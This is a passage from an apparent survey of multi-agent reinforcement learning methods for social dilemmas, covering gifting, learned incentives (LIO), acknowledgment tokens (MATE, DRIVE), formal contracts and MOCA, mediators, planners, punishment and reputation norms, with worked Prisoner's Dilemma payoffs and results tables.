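Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that zero-sum gifts don't change the pure Nash equilibria of a one-shot game (those in which no agent randomizes). All agents choose their actions and gifts simultaneously. Whatever the others do, an agent that gives an amount g ends up g worse off than if it had taken the same action and given nothing. So no equilibrium includes a gift, and without gifts the game is unchanged. In the running example,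 mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

Promising a gift doesn't help either. An offer of 2 in return for cooperation would appeal to both agents, but once the co-player has cooperated, the agent that made the offer does better by keeping the 2. A co-player that expects this will defect.

The proof covers only one-shot games. In a repeated game, an agent can make its behaviour depend on whether it received a gift earlier, and Wang and colleagues note that this can create new equilibria. The proof also assumes that agents choose their gifts selfishly. It therefore does not apply to LASE, in which agents share more with helpful co-players, because Kong and colleagues set the size of each gift by a formula.

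Gifts may still affect which equilibrium agents learn. Wang and colleagues trained Q-learners in Stag Hunts where an agent's reward is 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging, and −2, −6 or −10 for hunting alone. Each agent could give away a reward of 10. The table shows the share of 1,024 runs that ended with all agents hunting.

| Stag Hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, hunting alone costs 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
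| Two agents, hunting alone costs 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Two agents, hunting alone costs 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three agents, cost 6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four agents, cost 6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two agents, cost 6, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

In the one-shot games, a gift adds 10 to the recipient's payoff whether the recipient hunts or forages. The difference between the two payoffs stays the same, so gifts can't make hunting less risky in these games, contrary to Wang and colleagues' explanation.

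The benefit of gifts must come from the way the agents learn. Suppose two policy-gradient learners each hunt without giving 50% of the time and forage without giving 20% of the time. In the remaining 30%, they give 10 while hunting or foraging equally often. If an agent that hunts alone loses 6, hunting has an average payoff of −0.8 and foraging has a payoff of 1, leaving out gifts received. Giving lowers the agent's overall average to about −3.2, so hunting and foraging without giving are both better than average. A policy-gradient learner reinforces each action in proportion to its advantage over the average multiplied by how often the agent uses it. This product is about 1.2 for hunting and 0.8 for foraging, so the agent shifts towards hunting even though foraging has the higher payoff. Gifts can thus move learners to a better equilibrium that already exists, but the Prisoner's Dilemma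 has no such equilibrium.

### Learning what to pay for

Ordinary reinforcement learning is also bad at discovering useful gifts. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later, whereas the giver's algorithm looks for benefits within the same episode. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this with a method called LIO. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's observation and its co-players' actions and outputs a reward for each co-player. One round of training works as follows:

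1. The agents play an episode. Each one's reward is what it earns from the environment plus the incentives it receives.
2. Each agent updates its policy to increase this total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent calculates how its incentives changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own reward from the environment. It adjusts its incentive function to increase that reward, minus a cost for the incentives it paid in step 1.

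The fourth step differentiates through the recipient's update, a general way of steering other learners that LIO applies to payments.

In the running example, suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q and receives x for cooperating. Cooperation costs it 1, so with a step size β it changes q by β(x − 1). The payer gains three times any increase in q. Raising x slightly therefore gains the payer 3β per unit but costs it αq, where α is the weight on the cost of incentives. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, raising x is worthwhile only while q is below 0.3, so cooperation would hover around 30%. With α = 0.1, raising x is always worthwhile.

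LIO looks only one update ahead, but cooperation, once learned, can continue for many episodes. Yang and colleagues recognize that the cost of giving incentives can drive them to zero before they have a measurable effect, and suggest looking several updates ahead.

They prove that two LIO agents with exact gradients learn mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and their simulations showed the same result. But when they paired an LIO agent with a naive learner, the LIO agent defected while paying its partner to cooperate. With the running example's payoffs and a payment of 1.1, the LIO agent would earn 2.9 and its partner 1.1. Both do better than under mutual defection, but the LIO agent gets nearly all the gain, and the pair earns a total of 4 instead of the 6 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

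LIO is more useful where agents should do different jobs. In the Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 for doing so. Pairs of LIO agents came close to the maximum total of 9, and groups of three, where two must pull the lever, came close to their maximum of 8. Naive learners ended with negative totals. Policy-gradient agents that could give reward as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied greatly between runs.

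In two-agent Cleanup, one LIO agent learned to clean while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid it. Yang and colleagues paired the apple picker with scripted agents to test what it was paying for. For much of training, it paid more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it also paid for misses, probably because its training partner no longer missed and it had forgotten the difference.

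LIO requires access to its co-players' observations, actions and rewards. A decentralized version estimates their policies from their behaviour but still requires this information. Recipients can't refuse an incentive. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent agents from using incentives to exploit others.

Another problem is that in larger groups, the payments themselves can become a public goods dilemma. In the five-agent version of the running example, no co-player would cover an agent's cost of 1 alone, since each gains only 0.75. If several must contribute, each would prefer that the others pay.

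### Acknowledgment tokens

Another approach fixes the rules of payment in advance. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, propose MATE, in which agents exchange tokens that each count as a reward of x. After every step:

1. An agent whose situation is at least as good as it expected sends a token to each neighbour.
2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and checks whether its own situation has improved. If so, it sends back x. Otherwise it sends back −x.

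If both agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, each receives a token and a positive reply, each worth x, for a total payoff of R + 2x. If one exploits the other, the exploiter sends a token and gets a negative reply, which leaves it with T − x and its victim with S + x. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection, whatever the other agent does, if x is at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3. In the running example, these values are 1 and 1/3, so x must be at least 1.

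Giving a token to a cooperator doesn't reduce the sender's reward, so two cooperators together receive 4x that isn't deducted from anyone. This is fine as a training signal, but agents with separate owners couldn't use the tokens as money unless someone funded the extra 4x.

Phan and colleagues report that MATE achieved much more cooperation than earlier methods in three social dilemmas, using only local communication. But its performance depends on the size of the token. Altmann and colleagues varied it from 0 to 8 in the Coin Game, where, as in Unfair Coins, an agent loses 2 when another agent takes a coin of its colour. A token of 1 worked well with two, four and six agents, but failed with scaled-down rewards. With more agents, 1.5 was better and the range of suitable values narrowed.

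Tokens that were too large also failed, which the payoff formulas don't predict. This is possibly because a large token leaves even an exploited agent better off than it expected, so the agent acknowledges its exploiter instead of penalizing it. Cooperation also fell when two agents used tokens of different sizes, even if each size worked well when both agents used it.

MEDIATE, the method in the 2024 paper, lets agents set the token themselves. Each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it as its estimate of future reward changes. The agents then agree on a common value through a protocol that keeps their individual values private. Altmann and colleagues report that this outperformed fixed tokens. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) also adapts the tokens, by letting agents share how much their situations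 have improved and penalize themselves for inequality. Its four agents learned faster than with MATE.

### Incentives that survive a change of scale

If every payoff in the running example becomes ten times as large, the dilemma is the same, but an agent now gains 10 by defecting, and a token of 1 can't offset that. Payoffs do change in practice, for example when a sensor wears out or demand for a product rises. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed amounts.

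An agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current training epoch minus the reported reward. The first agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it calculated.

Suppose one agent in the running example keeps defecting while the other cooperates. The defector reports 4, and its victim, whose average is 0, replies −4. The defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 4, so the method has swapped T and S. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 3 and defecting yields 0. Against a defector, cooperating yields 4 and defecting yields 1. Multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change which action is better.

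The full swap takes time, because the victim's reply depends on its average. If one agent suddenly defects after both have cooperated for a long time, the victim's average is still close to 3. The victim replies with about −1, which leaves the defector with almost 3, nearly as much as it would have earned by cooperating. The defector loses much more if it defects repeatedly.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and a twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 runs each. When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE performed similarly in the larger games. They then changed the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise to five times their original size, a decay to below 2%, jumps to more than ten times, and an irregular wave. The first three hardly affected DRIVE. Cooperation dipped during the wave whenever rewards came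 close to zero, then recovered. MATE with a token of 1 withstood only the steady rise in Harvest, and in some cases did worse than naive learning.

Rescaling the rewards to a standard size doesn't solve the problem, as Altmann and colleagues argue in the paper's extended abstract. Rescaling keeps the learning updates stable but leaves the agents with the same reasons to defect.

The comparison with inequity aversion is less informative because Altmann and colleagues used the weights from Hughes and colleagues' experiments, including a guilt weight of 0.05. In a single round of their Prisoner's Dilemma, guilt removes the temptation to defect only if its weight is above 1/3, so inequity aversion was likely to perform poorly even before any reward changed.

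DRIVE also depends on honest replies. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false replies to impose unjustified penalties. They argue that withholding messages isn't worthwhile, because a silent agent loses the benefits of the exchange. But two agents that both cooperate gain nothing from the exchange, since their differences are zero. In the running example, an agent that defects and neither sends nor answers messages keeps its full reward of 4. Something would therefore have to bind selfish owners to the protocol.

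### Formal contracts

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents bind themselves with formal contracts, which transfer reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. A contract takes effect only if every agent agrees to it. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward they receive for it.

In the running example, let the contract require any agent that defects to pay x to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 4 − x instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector yields x instead of 0. If x is above 1, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Both agents should sign, because without the contract they would defect and get 1 each, while with it they cooperate and get 3 each, and neither has to pay.

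The table compares the payoffs each method presents to a learning agent. The LIO row includes the incentives the agent receives, but not those it gives to other agents.

| Method | Both cooperate | Agent cooperates alone | Agent defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| LIO, 1.5 for cooperating | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| MATE, token of 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| DRIVE, repeated exploitation | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
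| Contract, defector pays 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

In the five-agent version, the threshold for the contract stays at 1 if the payment is divided among the other four agents. Requiring unanimity also solves the problem of who pays. One agent's refusal to sign cancels the contract for everyone, so no agent can refuse and still benefit while the others pay.

Hughes and others had earlier proposed letting agents commit to actions, but Christoffersen and colleagues point out that no selfish agent would commit to cleaning the river in Cleanup without being paid. Agents could also trade shares in one another's rewards, an idea that *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) attributes to Schmid and others. If all agents held equal shares, this would amount to reward exchange.

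The formal model adds two stages before the original game:

1. One designated agent proposes a contract. For every state and joint action, the contract specifies how much each agent gains or loses, and these amounts add up to zero. It can also include a payment on signing.
2. All agents accept or reject it. If everyone accepts, the contract applies for the whole game. If anyone rejects it, they play the original game.

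### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem uses subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. Every agent's policy must be a best reply from every state onwards, including states the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as threatening not to clean under a contract that makes cleaning profitable.

Let R_max be the largest size of any single reward. The theorem applies if all agents observe the full state and the proposer can choose any contract with transfers of up to R_max/(1 − γ). The agents then achieve the highest possible collective return in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. The proof has four steps, which the running example illustrates.

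1. The proposer's gain has an upper limit. The others reject any contract that leaves them worse off than the original game. So the proposer can get at most the best collective return minus what the others would get without a contract, here 6 − 1 = 5.
2. Some contract reaches this limit. It prescribes policies that maximize the collective return and imposes a heavy fine for deviating from them. On signing, each of the others pays the proposer everything it gains from the deal. In the example, the co-player gains 3 − 1 = 2 and pays 2, so the proposer gets 5 and the co-player 1.
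3. The others can't keep rejecting such contracts in equilibrium. They are indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so rejection seems possible. But the proposer could then leave the co-player 1.01, or 1.001, and be sure of acceptance. Whatever it offered, a slightly smaller concession would be better, so it would have no best offer and there would be no equilibrium.
4. Only a contract that maximizes the collective return can give the proposer this much. With a smaller total, someone else would get less than in the original game and reject the contract.

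The proof sets the fine at R_max/(1 − γ). Since rewards can be negative, an agent might gain up to twice that by deviating, so the limit on transfers should be doubled. The argument otherwise stays the same.

### What contracts require

The second step shows that the outcome can be efficient but very unfair. In the example, a contract raises the proposer's return from 1 to 5 and leaves the other agent's at 1. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers to protect the other agents, but this may reduce the collective return.

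The theorem no longer holds if agents take turns proposing contracts, though that would seem fairer. An agent might behave badly to reach a state in which the other has to propose and must compensate it for signing. In Christoffersen and colleagues' example, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents sign a contract under which one cooperates and the other defects, so their total payoff is lower than under mutual cooperation. The theorem still holds if the same agent makes every proposal, even if it proposes repeatedly during the game.

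The theorem also requires a very rich set of contracts, since a contract may need a separate rule for every combination of state and joint action. Contracts that depend only on the current and next states are enough if deviations are detectable, meaning that the next state always reveals whether someone deviated and who it was.

Full observation matters because enforcing the contract requires knowing who broke it. Suppose an outside monitor in the running example catches each defection with probability d. The expected fine is then d·x, so x must exceed 1/d. The fine must be above 2 if the monitor catches half of all defections, and above 10 if it catches a tenth. If it catches none, no fine is large enough. False accusations would also be a problem, because they punish cooperators.

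Finally, somebody has to enforce the contract. In the model, signing a contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so they can't break it. Real agents could move their money elsewhere or refuse to pay, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

### MOCA: learning to propose and accept

Training agents directly on the game with contracts works in simple cases but is difficult in complex ones, because early in training the agents don't yet know how to benefit from a good contract. The proposer sees a poor result and may abandon the contract before the others have learned what to do under it.

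Christoffersen and colleagues' training procedure, MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), separates learning to play under a contract from learning to negotiate one. In the first phase, it draws contracts at random and trains the agents to play under each, so that they learn what each contract is worth to them. In the second phase, it freezes their behaviour in the game and trains only how they propose contracts and decide whether to accept them.

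To help the proposer explore, the second phase consults only two randomly chosen agents about each contract. With eight agents, a contract can therefore pass during training without consulting five of the seven agents other than the proposer, so the procedure tests unanimous consent only loosely.

The experiments compared MOCA with separate training, where agents selfishly maximize their own rewards, with gifting, and with joint training, where a single controller chooses everyone's actions. Each game had versions for 2, 4 and 8 agents, with five runs per method. A contract had only one adjustable number:

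- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment for defecting.
- In Public Goods, a payment for each unit an agent fails to invest.
- In Harvest, a payment for taking an apple with fewer than four others nearby.
- In Cleanup, a payment from the others for each piece of waste removed.
- In Emergency Merge, a payment from an ambulance to cars that let it pass.

The size of the payment needed can be calculated for Public Goods, where each of N agents invests between 0 and 1 and the group splits 1.2 times the total equally. Investing one unit costs an agent 1 and returns only 1.2/N to it. A selfish agent therefore invests fully only if the payment it owes for not investing exceeds 1 − 1.2/N, which is 0.4 for two agents and 0.85 for eight. Payments of up to 1.2 were allowed, which is large enough.

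| Game | MOCA compared with gifting and separate training | MOCA compared with joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Much higher return | Reached the optimum for 2, 4 and 8 agents |
| Public Goods | Much higher return | Lower return, especially in larger groups |
| Harvest | Higher for 4 and 8 agents; separate training best for 2 | At least as high for 4 and 8 agents |
| Cleanup | Higher return | At least as high |
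| Emergency Merge | Higher return | About the same |

With two agents, Harvest was hardly a dilemma because the map was large enough for both. Ordinary training with contracts was enough in Emergency Merge and did better than MOCA in Public Goods, but it performed poorly in Cleanup with four and eight agents. Joint training gets harder as agents are added because the number of joint actions grows exponentially, so a method that beats it may still be far from the best possible return.

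Emergency Merge shows most clearly why payments matter. The ambulance loses 100 for every step it is late, while each car loses only 1. The group does best if the cars make way, but the cars are then worse off unless the ambulance compensates them.

The results are good evidence that selfish learners can find and use a helpful contract from a small set. They are weaker evidence that agents could invent one, because the researchers had already decided which behaviour each contract would reward or penalize. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the agents in Harvest and Cleanup, which saw only part of the state, such as the nearest apple and the nearest other agent. But the simulator that calculated the payments had access to the full state, so the results suggest that contracts can work among agents with limited vision, provided that whoever enforces them sees enough.

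### Mediators

Agents can also bind themselves by consenting to let a third party, called a mediator, choose their actions. In the running example, suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both consent, and defects for an agent that consents alone.

| | Co-player consents | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent consents | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent cooperates | 0 | 3 | 0 |
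| Agent defects | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Consenting is never worse than acting alone, and it is better if the co-player also consents. The agents reach mutual cooperation without payments or fines, although refusing together remains an equilibrium. Christoffersen and colleagues describe a related mediator by McAleer and others, which proposes an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone.

A mediator without payments can't help when the best outcome requires some agents to make a sacrifice. The cars in Emergency Merge, for example, wouldn't authorize a mediator to stop them for the ambulance's benefit. Agents must also trust the mediator to choose their actions, which is a stronger demand than accepting a change in the rewards for those actions.

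### Planners that set incentives

A planner is an outside agent that observes everyone and learns which rewards or penalties to give. Altmann and colleagues mention such a design by Baumann and others. Like a LIO agent, a planner can learn how its payments change the recipients' behaviour, but it counts the benefit to the whole group. It would therefore pay for cooperation in the five-agent version of the running example, where no single co-player would.

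The planner needs money to make these payments. In the two-agent example, it could pay each cooperator 1.1 per round and recover the cost by charging each agent 1.1 regardless of what it does. The fixed charge doesn't affect the agents' choices, and two cooperators still get 3 each.

Whether the planner can ever stop paying depends on the game. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners return to defection when the payments end. In the Stag Hunt from the first section, hunting the stag alone pays 1 and hunting the hare pays 3, so a bonus above 2 for hunting the stag makes it the better choice whatever the partner does. Once both hunt the stag, each earns 4 without the bonus and would earn less by switching to the hare, so the planner can withdraw the bonus.

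A designer can also learn incentives before training and build them into the agents' rewards. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, do this for groups that have to withstand disruptions:

1. Two agents move at random in a small, fully visible version of Harvest, for 500 episodes. Halfway through each episode, some of the apples disappear.
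2. A score compares each episode with an undisturbed one, using the apples eaten, the apples left, inequality and the time agents go without food. It combines the measures so that a bad result on one pulls the whole score down.
3. A learning algorithm finds a reward function that gives higher totals to the episodes with higher scores.
4. New agents train on this shared reward plus their own reward for eating apples.

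The trained agents then faced three disruptions in each episode: a loss of apples, slower regrowth and a period in which one agent moved at random. They ate the last apple in 13.2% of episodes, far less often than agents trained only on their own rewards, and ate more apples in total. In a larger world with four agents, the last apple disappeared in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained on their own rewards. The average resilience score rose from 0.81 to 0.89, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

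Learning the reward reduces the work of designing it but doesn't remove that work. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues chose the best of 27 versions, and it relied on six features they selected by hand, such as the number of apples near each agent. Some other versions scored well on resilience because the agents hardly ate. Like other built-in preferences, the learned reward best suits a group with a single owner.

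## Do punishment and reputation deter aggression and free-riding?

Many of the games described so far give agents a beam that hurts, freezes or removes whoever it hits. An agent can fire it at a rival to keep the apples for itself, as in Gathering, or at a free-rider that eats apples while others clean the river. The action is the same in both cases, so whether it is a sanction or an attack depends on whom the beam hits and what that agent did beforehand.

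This also determines whether punishment deters anyone. Suppose that an agent in the running example loses F with probability d if it defects and with probability u if it cooperates. Defecting gains it 1, so cooperating is better only if

(d − u) · F > 1.

With a fine of F = 2, punishing 80% of defectors is enough to deter defection, because the expected fine is 1.6. If agents also punish half of all cooperators, a defector's expected fine is only 0.6 higher than a cooperator's, and agents again do better by defecting.

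### Who pays for punishment?

Under a formal contract, fines are automatic. Without one, some agent has to do the punishing, and it usually gives something up to do so, such as the time it spends chasing and aiming. In a one-shot game it gets nothing back later, so a selfish agent's threat to punish, like its promise of a gift, is not credible.

Repetition can make punishment worthwhile for the punisher. Suppose that punishing a defector reduces the punisher's reward by 1 and makes the defector cooperate in the next round. In the two-agent game, the punisher then gains 3, so punishing is worthwhile if its discount factor is above 1/3. In the five-agent version, the punisher gains only 0.75 from one round of the target's cooperation, which is less than the 1 it gave up. The same obstacle arises with payments. Even if the target went on cooperating for many rounds, each agent would prefer that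 another did the punishing, because punishment is itself a public good. This is called the second-order free-rider problem.

To keep agents from leaving punishment to others, Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms in 1986, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. But then someone must punish the agents that don't enforce the metanorm, and so on. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes a way to limit this regress, in which agents contribute to a fund for fines before the game begins. Agents that haven't contributed can then be identified even if nobody defects. A group can also reward punishers with resources or a better reputation, and a designer can give agents a motive to punish, such as envy.

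Punishment can also lose its benefits if the target retaliates, which leaves the punisher worse off. The same can happen if agents punish cooperators, for instance to weaken a competitor when everyone is looking for a good partner.

### Agents punished when they were paid to

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether learning agents would punish others even when doing so lowered their own reward. Five agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, with 20 runs per experiment. With direct punishment, each agent decided after each round whether to punish its partner. With third-party punishment, a randomly chosen bystander decided instead. In some versions, agents also chose their partners at the start of each episode based on each agent's reputation, which rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and fell by 1 when it defected.

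Punishing took 3 from the target and 10 from the punisher. If the target had defected, the punisher then received a reward of 7 or 12.

| Punishment | Punisher's net reward | Change in its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Target had cooperated | −10 | −3 |
| Target had defected, reward of 7 | −3 | +2 |
| Target had defected, reward of 12 | +2 | +2 |

With a reward of 7, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended up defecting. A better reputation and the chance to attract partners didn't make up for what agents lost by punishing. With a reward of 12, every population learned to cooperate.

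So these agents overcame the second-order problem only when they were rewarded for punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the reward to letting punishers take a wrongdoer's property, but the target loses only 3, so someone else would have to supply the other 9 each time. The environment also determined which punishments were just, so the agents never had to agree on what counted as wrongdoing.

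Among the paid punishers, bystanders produced more cooperation than partners did, and the two together produced the most. Reputation may explain part of this difference, because agents in the versions with bystanders also saw reputations while playing. Yet populations where only partners punished earned the highest total reward, and those where both punished earned the lowest.

Dasgupta and Musolesi trace this to how agents learned to choose their targets. Under direct punishment, most agents defected for about 350 episodes, and early on they often punished cooperators. With so many defectors around, they had plenty of chances to learn that punishment benefited them only when they aimed it at defectors. Once cooperation spread, they had little reason to punish anyone. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread so early that agents had too few defectors to learn from. They never entirely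 stopped punishing cooperators, which reduced the rewards of both the punisher and the punished.

Rules that benefit no one may help agents learn whom to punish by giving them more practice. Dasgupta and Musolesi cite work by Köster and others in which agents punished innocent co-players less often when their environment included such "silly rules".

### Learning what the group punishes

Someone had to tell Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents which punishments were just. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let agents work this out from one another's behaviour. Their method, the Classifier Norm Model, assumes that all agents can see every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. Holding fire counts as approval. Each agent then learns as follows:

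1. It trains a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a single image whether the group would zap the agent in view.
2. If it zaps someone, it receives a small intrinsic reward when the classifier gives a zap a probability of at least one half, and a penalty when the probability is lower. It gets neither for holding fire.
3. It trains its policy on this intrinsic reward plus its ordinary reward.
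4. After 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game, it stops updating the classifier.

The agents don't need to know one another's rewards or policies, which suits agents with different owners.

Vinitsky and colleagues used two games in which agents must divide up work and agree on which work to do. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents can replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. In a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, apples grow best when agents concentrate on removing one kind. Agents take on the colour of their latest work and turn grey after eating without working, so free-riders are easy to spot.

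A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and gives it a penalty of 10. In both games, agents with the classifier earned a higher collective return than ordinary learners, even after subtracting these penalties. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour covered more than half of the berry sites on average.

The agents did not always settle on a good norm. In some runs they planted mostly blue berries, which none of them preferred. If agents happen to plant blue and punish free-riders early in training, the classifiers learn this pattern and the intrinsic reward reinforces it.

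In further tests in Cleanup, when agents kept updating the classifier, the collective return rose early and then fell, possibly because free-riding had become rare and the classifier, with no examples left to learn from, lost its ability to recognize it. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did worse than those with access to all zaps, but better than ordinary learners.

Agents also receive intrinsic reward for punishing, so the second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise in training. In Cleanup, an agent got as much intrinsic reward for an approved zap as it got game reward for an apple. An owner who wanted their agent only to collect apples would remove the reward for punishing and let the other agents enforce the norm.

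Rewarding agents for punishing can also fail. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, included a norm-based method that does this among their comparisons. In the Coin Game, agents trained with it learned to punish every action to earn the intrinsic reward and never learned to collect coins.

### Punishing less when it doesn't work

Tang and colleagues propose Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), which has no reward for punishing. Each agent instead follows a fixed rule:

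1. For each co-player, it trains a network to find the actions that would reduce its own reward most. The network gives each of the co-player's possible actions a probability, and more harmful actions get higher ones.
2. It counts an action as a defection if its probability is above the average, which is 1 divided by the number of actions.
3. It sets the severity of the punishment to that probability divided by the highest one. The most harmful action gets the full fine, and milder ones get part of it.
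4. It divides time into windows and checks whether the co-player defected less often than before. If not, it counts the window as a failure, unless defections were already very rare.
5. It punishes defections with a probability equal to 1 minus the share of past windows that failed.

Punishing another agent lowers the punisher's own reward in proportion to the punishment's severity. Each agent trains its policy on its reward from the game minus the penalties it receives and the deductions for punishing others.

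If a co-player defects constantly, the probability of punishment falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, so the punisher gives up less reward. But a stubborn co-player may then often escape punishment. In the running example, a full fine of 1.5 deters defection only while the probability is above 2/3. Tang and colleagues tested the rule against scripted defectors and ordinary learners, but neither was trying to outlast the punishment.

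They also derive the fine needed to deter free-riding in a public goods game, where five agents can each contribute 1 to a pot that is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so it loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a defector δ, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, so δ must be above 0.1. In simulations, full cooperation required a slightly larger fine. A fine of 0.3 was enough at every punishment cost they tested, up to 1.4, while a fine of 0.2 worked only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

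The derivation omits the cost of punishing because the rule makes punishing automatic, so an agent bears that cost whether or not it contributes. With the fine of 0.7 from Tang and colleagues' main experiment, a defector loses 2.8. If one agent stopped punishing, the defector would still lose 2.1, far more than the 0.4 it gains by defecting. The agent that stopped would save its own costs without weakening cooperation, so every agent's owner has a reason to switch the rule off.

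The larger tests used four games: the Coin Game, a Stag Hunt on a grid, a game where anyone can clear snow for everyone's benefit, and a twelve-agent foraging game where some agents can pick forbidden berries that ruin the harvest for the rest. APC had the highest collective return in all four. The table compares APC with two altered versions.

| Version | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
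|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained network identifies defections | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Probability of punishment always 1 | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Agents that punished arbitrary actions did very poorly, which is good evidence that the choice of target matters more than the existence of fines. The adaptive probability made almost no difference when all agents used APC, since they soon stopped defecting. It reduced lost reward mainly against opponents that didn't respond. These returns leave out fines and the reward agents gave up to impose them, so they don't show how much reward the agents lost during training to achieve cooperation.

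### How reputation can replace punishment

An agent can also respond to defection by withholding help, which keeps the reward it would have given up by helping. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those who have helped others, so cooperation doesn't require the same two agents to meet again. Someone must observe what agents do and update their reputations, and each agent must be able to find out its partner's reputation.

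In this literature, a social norm is the rule for assigning reputations. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) lists four common norms for the donation game. The table shows the reputation a donor receives under each.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
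| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose the agents in the running example use stern judging, cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones. An agent that defects against a good partner gains 1. It then loses 3 when its next partner defects against it, although it can restore its reputation by cooperating in that round. Cooperation is better if 3γ > 1, so γ must be above 1/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. If others hear of only half of all defections, γ must be above 2/3.

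Image scoring requires less information, because an observer doesn't need to know the recipient's reputation. But it gives agents no reason to refuse a defector. When γ is above 1/3, an agent does better by helping a partner with a bad reputation than by refusing and losing its own good one. If everyone does so, defectors keep receiving help and reputation no longer deters them.

Even with a workable norm, agents may not learn to cooperate. When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed punishment and partner choice but let agents see reputations and past moves, all the agents ended up defecting. They cite an explanation by Anastassacos and others that reputation turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, with a good equilibrium that learners often miss. Agents have no reason to earn a good reputation unless others treat agents with good reputations better.

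Letting agents choose their partners can help them cooperate. In earlier work by Anastassacos and others, learners that could choose partners based on each candidate's latest move learned to cooperate. This makes it surprising that Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations failed to cooperate when punishing was unprofitable, even when agents could choose partners. Reputations in their study combined many past actions, including punishments, which may have made the reputations harder to interpret.

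### When reputation depends on group membership

Smit and Santos divided agents into a majority and a minority. Each norm combined a rule for judging behaviour within a group with a rule for judging behaviour between groups, and the two could differ, which gave 256 possible norms. One norm applies stern judging within groups and simple standing between them. Under it, an agent loses its good reputation for helping a member of its own group who has a bad reputation, but not for helping an outsider who has one.

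The researchers first calculated which strategies are stable under each norm, then simulated Q-learners. Learning is difficult because donating itself only lowers the donor's payoff, and any benefit comes later and from someone else. Each agent therefore treated any help it received as a reward for its most recent choice as a donor.

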